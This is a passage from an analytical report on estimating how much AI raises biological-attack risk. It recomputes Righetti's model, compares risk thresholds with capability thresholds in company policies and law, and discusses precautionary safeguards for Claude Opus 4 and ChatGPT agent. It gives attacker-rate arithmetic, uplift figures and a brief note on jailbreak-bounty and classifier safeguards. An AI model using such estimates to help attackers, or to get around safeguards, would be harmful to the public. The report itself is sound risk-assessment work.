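| Attacks per 1,000 years | 6.0 → 12.1 | 2.0 → 43.6 | 0.7 → 13.2 |

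The three groups together carry out 8.7 attacks per 1,000 years without AI and 68.8 with it. If one attack in five starts an epidemic, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.17% without AI and 1.4% with it. Righetti's published figures are 0.15% without AI (90% credible interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with it (0.15% to 13%).

The hand calculation also shows that a label in Righetti's summary table is wrong. The table describes the third row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", which is the opposite of the description above. If that were right, only 33% of the biologists and 67% of everybody else would avoid being caught or stopped. The baseline would hardly change, because fewer biologists and more of the others would succeed, but the figure with AI would be 2.4%, more than twice the published one. Elsewhere Righetti defines the same parameter as a success rate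 and gives nearly the same values, so the numbers are shares of people who are *not* stopped.

Some of Righetti's tables give 26% instead of 33% for the two less expert groups. Using 26% gives results of 0.16% and 1.1%, closer to the published figures.

### Why a simulation gives a different answer

Righetti used a Monte Carlo simulation rather than multiplying a single number for each parameter. A computer drew a value for each parameter from its range of plausible values, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. Righetti reported the median result.

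Adding the median risks for separate groups does not generally give the median risk for all of them together. Righetti's median chance of an attack in a given year is 0.35% for the biologists, 0.1% for the graduates and 0.05% for the others. These add up to 0.5%, but the median for all three groups together is about 1%. Each group has a small chance of a very high value, and at least one of the three is more likely to have one than any single group is.

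Some of the central values also look like averages, which are higher than medians when a range is skewed toward high values. Righetti puts deaths in an epidemic at 2.5 million, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. A lognormal curve with that range has a median of 1 million and an average of about 2.7 million. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million therefore gives 3,750 deaths a year, almost twice Righetti's published median of 2,000.

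### How much of the increase comes from the test

The imagined laboratory trial measures only how many science graduates succeed. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the success rate of biologists and multiply that of other people by ten. He further assumes that graduates and other people would be twice as willing to try once they had a better chance of succeeding. Adding these changes to the hand calculation one at a time gives the following results.

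| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| AI also helps biologists and other people | 0.81% |
| Graduates and other people also become more willing to try | 1.4% |

The trial result accounts for 0.4 of the 1.2 percentage points. Nearly half of the increase comes from the assumption about willingness, which is among the parameters with the least evidence. It is reasonable to assume that willingness would rise, but the doubling is a guess. The planning test doesn't change any of the numbers, because Righetti assumes that better plans would be cancelled out by the lower ability of the extra people who get through the laboratory stage.

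The model also shows why it matters whom AI helps. Without AI, biologists with doctorates account for about 70% of the attacks, although they are by far the smallest group. With AI, science graduates account for 63%. A test that measured help only for experts would miss most of the increase in Righetti's scenario.

The results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial are consistent with AI raising novices' success rate by up to about seven percentage points, so the mid-2025 models probably fell short of Righetti's ten. A trial can change the estimated risk even when it finds no effect of AI, because its results can also change the baseline. Of the novices with only the internet, 6.6% completed the main tasks, whereas Righetti assumed that 1% of graduates could make a virus. Replacing 1% with 6.6% raises the baseline in the hand calculation from 0.17% to 0.4%. However, 6.6% is too high for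 an attacker, who would work in harder conditions than the novices did.

### How errors combine

Suppose that each of the six parameters could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so that an estimate of 30 means somewhere between 10 and 90. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale the errors add like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the combined error grows with the square root of the number of parameters:

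3^√6 ≈ 15.

The product is then uncertain by a factor of 15 either way. Applied to 2,000 deaths a year, that factor would give a range of about 140 to 30,000, close to Righetti's published range of 146 to 35,000.

If every error goes in the same direction, none cancel out and the factor is 3^6, or 729, which gives a range of three to 1.5 million deaths a year. The true factor is probably between 15 and 729, because one mistaken belief can affect several estimates. An analyst who overrates how easy biology has become will probably overrate both laboratory success and the number of people who think an attack is worth trying. A modest correlation of 0.2 between every pair of errors raises the factor from 15 to 45.

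Righetti allows for one such link. Reviewers pointed out that anyone able to make a virus is probably also better than average at avoiding mistakes elsewhere, so Righetti estimated operational success only for people who had already succeeded in the laboratory. But the three groups' errors seem to be independent in the simulation. The chance of an attack is uncertain by a factor of 17 either way for biologists alone, but by only about nine for all three groups together. The uncertainty can shrink like this only if a high value for one group often coincides with a low value for another. But if Righetti has underestimated biologists' willingness to attack, the estimates for the other two groups are probably too low as well. The published range is therefore likely too narrow.

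The same arithmetic helps researchers decide what to study next. If they knew exactly how many biologists have the means to attempt an attack, the uncertainty for that group would fall only from a factor of 17 to a factor of 14. If they knew how many would try, it would fall to a factor of about five.

### What the reviewers thought

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose specialists with differing views, including Kathleen Vogel, who had criticised earlier threat assessments for neglecting hands-on skill. Each reviewer gave a range for every parameter, saw the result those ranges implied, and could then override it.

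The reviewers' median estimate for the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) without AI and 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) with it. Both figures are a little lower than Righetti's, but the ratio between them is similar. Individual reviewers disagreed widely, and some gave 90% ranges for the same parameter that did not overlap.

The agreement on the medians is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft, including its estimates and reasons, before giving their own estimates, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. The 2025 forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute are not independent support either. Righetti co-wrote that study and used its survey to estimate several parameters, and the institute recommended the superforecasters because of their answers to that survey.

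The specialists' medians are also hard to reconcile. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% without AI to 0.6% with it, but their median estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. The median answer to each question can come from a different person, so a set of medians can't always be read as one coherent view, even if each specialist was consistent.

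### Converting benchmark scores in cyber security

Righetti starts from a trial with human participants, which is slow and expensive. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have instead tried to convert benchmark scores into risk estimates, beginning with cyber attacks.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, studied one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company must create working malware. They told experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI, and showed them five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. The fastest human teams had solved these five in times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with an AI system that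 could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

The estimates rose to between 30% and 35% for the AI models of the time, and to between 40% and 65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark. But only five people's answers counted, and some participants said seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had nudged their estimates up.

The experts had split into two discussion groups, which drew different conclusions from the same puzzles. For one puzzle that had taken the fastest humans four hours, the three people in one group settled on 55% to 60%, while both people in the other said 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable AI system would help them a lot. The second thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles, so solving puzzles shows little. Both groups already accepted the benchmark score, so more scores wouldn't settle their disagreement.

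*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a later paper (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), sets out a full method. An analyst chooses the scenarios, breaks each one into parameters, and estimates what their values would be without AI. The analyst then picks benchmarks, asks experts how each parameter would change with benchmark scores, and combines the answers in a simulation.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They estimated that the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one kind of attack. For the others, the researchers asked language models to play the part of experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. Where the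 researchers could compare the two, the language models gave similar probabilities to the human experts but often gave lower estimates of the increase in quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### What carries over to biology

The method is also meant for biological weapons, and its structure is easy to apply to them because Righetti's model already has very similar parts. A biology benchmark could also rate its questions by how long experts need to answer them, as Cybench does, so that a higher score would correspond to a harder task.

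The shortage of data on biological catastrophes is a bigger problem. For cyber attacks, the researchers could base their estimates of the risk without AI on police records, security companies' reports and past cases. They can also discover errors fairly soon. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, somebody can look for the mistake. A model of biological catastrophe, by contrast, could be wrong by a factor of ten for decades without anyone noticing.

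Human experts in the cyber study also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the chance that an attack succeeds. Unlike probabilities, quantities aren't capped at 100%. In biology, the equivalent quantities are how many people would attempt an attack and how many would die, so much of the uncertainty would remain even with better benchmarks.

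The disagreement between the two discussion groups also applies here. Novices in the laboratory trial gained little from using AI models, even though models were already outscoring expert virologists on written tests. This supports the more cautious group's view, at least for work that people have to do by hand.

### Do weak numbers help?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Righetti's subject is narrower, and some relevant data exist, but much of the objection still applies. Nobody has a good way to estimate how many people would try to cause an epidemic, and nobody can check the final figure against events.

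Righetti accepts that the figures are highly uncertain but thinks that writing them down shows which assumptions people disagree about. Murray and colleagues make the same case for publishing their cyber estimates. The hand calculation above is good evidence for this view. A reader can find the mislabelled row, and can work out that two-thirds of the increase doesn't come from the laboratory trial, only because Righetti published the numbers instead of just saying that AI would "significantly" raise the risk.

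Many people who use a risk figure ignore the uncertainty behind it, as most of those who quoted the Lugar survey did. Righetti's headline figure of $100 billion a year in added harm could easily be misused in the same way, because quoting it alone makes the estimate look much firmer than it is. It comes from multiplying 12,000 added deaths by $8.75 million each. The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 added deaths, or about $50 billion, and the specialists' medians imply 2,000, or less than $20 billion.

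According to Righetti, the risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn proposed in 2009 that assessments of terrorism should be "semi-quantitative", combining numbers with qualitative considerations. One way to do this is to replace exact probabilities with broad bands. Murray and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) whose bands span whole orders of magnitude.

Broad bands make an estimate look less precise, but they can also hide or exaggerate a change. Suppose one band runs from 0.1% to 1% a year and the next from 1% to 10%. Righetti's estimates, 0.15% and 1.05%, fall into different bands, so AI appears to move the risk up a level. The reviewers' estimates, 0.1% and 0.6%, fall into the same band, so AI appears to change nothing, although the reviewers think it would make an epidemic six times as likely. Analysts who use bands should therefore also publish the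 numbers behind them and the quality of the evidence for each number.

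## How are thresholds set when the risk cannot be measured?

Even with a reliable estimate of the risk from an AI system, someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much. Aviation and nuclear regulators set limits as probabilities, but AI developers mostly describe an ability that a model must not have without extra safeguards. None of the company policies, European rules or American state laws compared below sets a maximum probability of a biological catastrophe.

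### Limiting the risk or the capability

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. With a risk threshold, a company might refuse to release a model that raised the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic by more than 0.1 percentage points. With a capability threshold, it might add safeguards to any model that could help science graduates make a virus.

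Some researchers consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they address what the public cares about. A company that applies the same risk limit to every danger will also divide its safety budget more consistently. If it sets the limit in advance, it can't wait for the estimate and then decide that the result is acceptable. It can also choose how to reduce the risk, whereas a rule that ties one capability to one set of safeguards may lock in the wrong ones.

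A risk threshold is only as reliable as the risk estimate it depends on, and evaluators can test a model's abilities much more reliably than they can estimate the resulting harm. A company also has a reason to produce a low estimate if its launch depends on one. Whoever sets the threshold must weigh harms against benefits and decide how much the cost of safeguards should count and how to treat uncertainty. This is harder for general-purpose AI because the same biological knowledge can help both an attacker and a vaccine researcher.

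Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk it would accept, then use a risk model to work out how capable a system must be to exceed that limit. That level of capability would become the company's capability threshold, and day to day, evaluators would test only for it. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to work out which safety measures a plant needs. Because the risk estimates are so weak, the limit should inform the choice of capability threshold without settling it.

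Righetti's model can illustrate the procedure. In the hand calculation above, each extra science graduate per hundred who can make a virus adds about 0.04 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. If a company limited the added risk to 0.1 percentage points a year, its capability threshold would be 2.5 extra graduates per hundred. But if the other factors are as uncertain as Righetti's baseline, the right threshold could be from 0.3 to 19 per hundred. Even with a clear risk limit, the company would have to choose the capability threshold largely by judgement.

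Regulators also use a cruder filter, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and places stricter duties on its developer. Anybody with the training records can calculate this number early, but it is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for closer study.

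### What a numerical limit needs

The US Federal Aviation Administration says that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. It put this figure in its guidance in 1988 and kept it in the 2024 revision.

Accident records supplied the starting point. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of these. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them:

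1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The 100 was a convenient guess, but the accident rate was a measurement.

No manufacturer can test an aircraft against this limit directly. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight-hours would take about three billion flight-hours without that failure, and a new airliner flies only a few thousand in testing. So engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate the chance that several fail together. Airline service later provides a check on that calculation. If the world's airlines fly 60 million hours a year, a failure that just meets the limit should happen about once in 17 years, so several in one year would show that the calculation was wrong.

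In British nuclear regulation, the risk of death for a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. To estimate the risk, operators can use the failure records of individual parts and about 20,000 reactor-years of experience worldwide. In the three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, five reactor cores melted, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That average is crude, since it mixes very different designs, but it would be enough to discredit a claim of one meltdown per million reactor-years.

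No comparable records exist for biological attacks. Borrowing a limit from another industry doesn't help much either, because the result depends on which limit is chosen. Righetti's central estimates imply that AI would add 12,000 deaths a year. Averaged over the world's eight billion people, that is a yearly risk of about 1.5 in a million per person, close to Britain's limit for a broadly acceptable risk.

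British nuclear regulators have a separate target for accidents that kill 100 people or more, with an upper level of 1 in 100,000 per site per year. Righetti estimates that AI would add about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. That is 900 times the British level, for a much worse event. The same estimate therefore looks nearly acceptable as a risk to each person but far from acceptable as a risk of disaster. Choosing between these views depends on whether a million deaths at once are worse than a million spread over many years, which better data wouldn't settle.

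Regulators in other fields make such value judgements openly. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits on the risk they pose to people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

### The companies' biological thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies. METR introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic describes its original policy as following an "if-then" principle, under which the company must add stricter safeguards if a model passes a stated level of ability.

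The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's evaluators call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-1 covers weapons that somebody has already developed.

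CB-2 covers new weapons and a much more capable attacker. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, all the way from designing an agent to releasing it. According to the footnotes, only a few hundred such specialists exist, the team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes, and the weapon must be able to have consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

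A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means relative to OpenAI's 2021 baseline, and a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human help. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

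OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria, including that tests can track them. Nuclear and radiological weapons don't currently meet all five, so they have no threshold. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, but it applied the existing version in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* classed a model as Critical for cyber security.

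Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on "critical capability levels". To define one, the company analyses the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the minimum abilities the model would need. The 2025 definition for CBRN weapons covers help to actors with low to medium resources that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". In April 2026, the company added lower "tracked capability levels" for CBRN and some other risks, which cover possible harm that is significant but less than severe.

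Google DeepMind can still release a model that passes one of its levels if it judges that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. One of the considerations it lists for that judgment is how often related events have happened and how bad they were.

### European and American rules

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers models that significantly lower the barriers to CBRN attacks or significantly increase their potential impact. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm, though they may do so in words. They also agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may add estimates of risk, but each company chooses where to set them.

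California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to harm above the law's cut-off in a single incident. One way a model could contribute is by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from sources other than AI models, so public information is the baseline.

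New York's legislature originally passed the RAISE Act with a cut-off of 100 deaths or serious injuries. That version would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The amended law follows California's approach, in which large developers publish a safety framework and choose their own thresholds.

| | Severity | Probability | Actor | Baseline |
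|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | In words: "catastrophic damages" | None | People with basic technical backgrounds | None in the definition |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | At least as bad as COVID-19 | None | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | Novices | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Comparable to the most dangerous class of agents | None | An expert, or the model without human help | None |
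| Google DeepMind, critical level (2025 wording) | In words: "severe scale" | "Expected harm", with no amount | Actors with low to medium resources | Implied, with no date |
| EU code of practice | In words | Companies must estimate it, but no limit | Malicious actors | Implied, with no date |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material", with no number | Not restricted | Public information, in SB 53 |

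Companies and lawmakers have been most precise about who the attacker is and how severe the harm would be, but their thresholds for harm differ enormously. The Sverdlovsk leak, with at least 66 deaths, exceeded California's cut-off but would fall far below OpenAI's. COVID-19 has caused about seven million confirmed deaths, more than 100,000 times California's number. These thresholds may be compatible, because California's definition determines which dangers a company must address, while CB-2 determines when it adds particular safeguards. Anthropic addresses California's definition in a separate document for this reason. But a company could follow its own policy and still omit many attacks that the law covers.

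The probability column is nearly empty. Anthropic comes closest to setting a limit on risk in its industry-wide recommendations. At CB-1, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This would be a risk threshold if a number replaced "significantly".

### How much uplift is significant?

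Anthropic did put a number on the word in 2025, when it treated a fivefold uplift as significant in its planning trial.

A ratio like this can follow from a limit on risk, but only with two further estimates. Let b be the yearly chance of an epidemic without AI, w the share of that chance that comes from novices, and u the factor by which AI multiplies novices' chance of success. If AI changes nothing else, then

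added yearly chance = b × w × (u − 1).

If L is the largest acceptable addition, the highest acceptable uplift is

u = 1 + L / (b × w).

The next table applies this to Righetti's baseline range. It assumes that novices account for 30% of the baseline risk, roughly the share of the attacks in Righetti's analysis that come from people without a doctorate in laboratory biology. The limit is again 0.1 percentage points.

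| Yearly chance without AI | Highest acceptable uplift | Chance added by a fivefold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 18 | 0.02 points |
| 0.15% | 3.2 | 0.18 points |
| 1.4% | 1.2 | 1.7 points |

A fivefold threshold is too strict in the first row and far too lax in the last. An outsider who knows only that a company chose fivefold can't tell how much risk it was prepared to accept, because the risk added at that threshold could vary seventyfold.

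The planning trial also measured scores instead of successes, so the uplift ratio depends partly on how the plans were marked. The average scores were 25 out of 100 without AI and about 63 with it, an uplift of 2.5. If 20 of those points were for things that everybody gets right, leaving them out would change the scores to 5 and 43 and the uplift to 8.6. A company can avoid this problem by setting the threshold as a share of people who complete a task, since zero then means that nobody completed it.

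Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without waiting for a result showing fivefold uplift. Its current policy contains no uplift level. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it has organised its recommendations around arguments for safety.

### Words that leave room for discretion

Critics often object that words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" let a company decide what its threshold means after seeing the results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or 100%. Among Righetti's 20 million science graduates, that would be anywhere from 2,000 people newly able to do it to all 20 million.

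A company can also change a threshold's wording. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold "to better track the threat model of concern" and called the change a clarification. The earlier version concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert support, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that monitors changes to companies' terms.

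The new wording is clearer because it names the kind of expertise the model must replace, but it also seems harder to meet. A model that greatly helped a team with half the steps might have met the old threshold, but it wouldn't meet the new one, which requires the model to substitute for a leading specialist from start to finish. Outside readers have no number they can use to check whether the threshold has risen.

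The argument for vague wording is that evaluators learn things that nobody could have written into a rule beforehand. If Anthropic had tied a threshold to a particular biology exam in 2023, that threshold would have been of little use once most models passed the exam. Anthropic values this flexibility but admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

### Developers who grade themselves

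Discretion matters more when the company that benefits from a release also interprets the threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff makes recommendations that leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new lower levels but criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

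The evidence for such a judgement can also be thin. MCNAIR reviewed the published evidence on whether Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2 and found that Anthropic based its negative answer mostly on sessions in which experts probed the model. Some of these sessions may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, replacing one or two could change the conclusion.

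Outside review is growing but still limited. Anthropic commits to an external review of its risk reports only if a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. A trust that helps govern the company can request a review at other times. Anthropic also plans a roughly yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, but this wouldn't cover whether its conclusions were right. It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk society should accept.

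A numerical limit doesn't remove the problem of self-grading. Before two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing had classed a malfunction of the flight-control software involved as less than catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct it. The limit of one in a billion was exact and had decades of evidence behind it, but it didn't apply to that malfunction because of Boeing's own assumption.

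### Firmer limits and false precision

Some researchers want firmer thresholds despite the uncertainty. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue that developers and governments should aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect". They prefer imperfect limits that prevent intolerable harm to waiting for data that may arrive only after the harm has occurred. This position is reasonable for biological catastrophes because waiting would add little data.

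The usual objection to an exact limit is that it creates false precision. A small example is Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, in which a number made a commitment look more testable than it was. The policy called for a safety buffer based on a sixfold increase in the scale of a model's training, so that evaluators would have warning before a model developed a dangerous ability. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer. Its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of that kind, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts.

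The example is a better argument against untestable numbers than against numbers in general. A company could commit to adding safeguards if AI raises the share of novices who can complete a stated set of laboratory tasks by ten percentage points. This would still be a capability threshold, and the company could apply it without knowing the yearly chance of an epidemic. If 5% of novices succeed without AI and 15% with it, a trial with about 140 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the formula used above for laboratory trials. Such a trial would be about twice the size of the largest so far.

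The same company couldn't realistically enforce a limit of one extra novice in every hundred, because detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 8,000 people in each group. Yet if the upper end of Righetti's range is right, one extra graduate in a hundred would add almost 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. A trial may therefore fail to detect an uplift that is large enough to matter.

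Developers can allow for this by acting before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that should flag a model if it might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Developers also have to judge how wide to make this margin. If it is too narrow, a model can become dangerous between tests without being noticed, and if it is too wide, the company will restrict harmless models that would have helped biologists.

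## How do developers decide when a danger cannot be ruled out?

A developer may not know whether a new model has reached even a carefully defined capability threshold, because test results can conflict. Its next step depends on the burden of proof. In a rule-out decision, the developer adds safeguards unless tests show that the dangerous capability is absent, whereas a rule-in decision calls for them only once tests show that the capability is present. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with stricter biological safeguards, although neither had shown that its model was dangerous.

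### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose that developers test 100 models, of which ten are dangerous, and get these invented results.

| Test result | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Danger clearly absent | 1 | 60 |
| Unclear | 5 | 30 |
| Danger clearly present | 4 | 0 |

With rule-out decisions, developers restrict the 39 models in the last two rows, 30 of which are harmless, and miss one dangerous model. With rule-in decisions, they restrict only four models, all dangerous, and release the other six dangerous ones without extra safeguards. Better tests would move models out of the middle row, so the choice between rule-out and rule-in decisions would matter less.

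A developer can wrongly rule out a danger if its tests are misleading. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that assessments may create a false sense of security if they rely on inadequate benchmarks or on attackers' lack of hands-on skill. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case involved chemistry rather than virology, so it is weak evidence about how hard a biological attack would be, but it is a good reason not to treat inexperience as proof of safety.

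Anthropic's 2025 policy required stricter protections for any model that had reached a threshold. Anthropic explained that May that the policy also required them for any model the company had not yet found to be far enough below one.

### When a wide range still settles the choice

Which mistake is worse depends on what each one costs. A developer that wants to minimise expected losses should add a safeguard when

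Δp × L × f > C,

where Δp is the yearly probability of a catastrophe that the model adds, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, f is the share of the added risk that the safeguard removes, and C is the safeguard's yearly cost. The break-even probability is therefore C / (L × f).

In an example with invented figures, a developer thinks that its model adds between 0.01% and 1% a year to the chance of a catastrophe, a hundredfold range, and that the loss would be $10 trillion. A loss of that size is plausible, since Anthropic has cited an estimate that COVID-19 did $16 trillion of harm in the United States alone.

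| Safeguard | Share of added risk removed | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit if Δp is 0.01% | Yearly benefit if Δp is 1% | Break-even Δp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for a narrow set of weapons questions | 50% | $200 million | $500 million | $50 billion | 0.004% |
| Block on most biology research | 80% | $8 billion | $800 million | $80 billion | 0.1% |
| Withdrawal of the model | 100% | $200 billion | $1 billion | $100 billion | 2% |

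The narrow filter is worth using anywhere in the range and withdrawing the model is never worth it, so the developer doesn't need a better estimate of the risk to decide on either. It needs one only to decide on the broad block, because the break-even point of 0.1% is in the middle of the range.

If the narrow filter is already running, the broad block removes only a further 30% of the risk for an extra $7.8 billion, which raises its break-even point to 0.26%. A developer that compares each safeguard with no safeguards at all will therefore tend to buy too many.

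The developer can still decide about the broad block by using its average estimate of Δp. If it spreads its belief evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 1%, so that a value below 0.1% is as likely as one above it, the average is about 0.21%. This is about twice the scale's midpoint of 0.1%, because the high values raise the average more than the low values lower it. An average of 0.21% justifies the broad block compared with doing nothing, but not as an addition to the filter.

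The value of f is often as uncertain as Δp. If attackers can easily switch to an equally capable model without safeguards, the filter might remove only 1% of the added risk instead of 50%. Its break-even point would then rise from 0.004% to 0.2%, and it would no longer be obvious that the filter is worth using.

Developers also have a reason to add a filter before testing is finished, because they can remove it if later tests rule out the danger, but they can't undo an epidemic. This reasoning holds only if they do continue testing.

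### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not determined that the model crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training do weapons work, but it could no longer rule this out. The model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that stand in for such work, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Some outside experts also said the model behaved differently from any they had tested before.

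In Anthropic's planning trial, the measured uplift for Claude Opus 4 was 2.53, close to the threshold of 2.8 given in the company's *Risk Report* (February 2026). That threshold is well below the fivefold uplift that the company had described as significant. The report also gives margins of plus or minus 13 percentage points for Opus 4 and 11 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 42%.

| | Score | Range | Uplift over the internet group |
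|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 50% to 76% | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 31% to 53% | 1.2 to 2.1 |

Opus 4's range includes the threshold and Sonnet 4's does not, even before allowing for uncertainty about the internet group's score. This fits Anthropic's decision to rule out the danger for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4. Under a rule-in decision, Opus 4 would not have required the stricter protections, because its measured uplift was below 2.8 and every participant's plan contained critical failures.

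After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to protect its next leading model whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice in running them.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers that read requests and answers as they were produced and blocked a narrow range of harmful information. To train them, Anthropic listed prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, then had a model write examples of each. It also offered rewards for reports of "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get past the protections across many questions. To prevent theft of the model's parameters, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions from some of the blocking.

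### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having reached OpenAI's High threshold for biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI called this a precaution. Like Anthropic, it relied on judgement to reach a decision from unclear results, and it used classifiers as a central safeguard.

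Google DeepMind and xAI have also said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*. Once a developer says this about a model, its case for releasing the model depends on the safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, though not a complete argument that the models were safe. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about how well its safeguards worked, and xAI had mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were. Knowing that a developer treats a model as potentially dangerous therefore tells readers little about how much protection it has added.

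### Still undecided in February 2026

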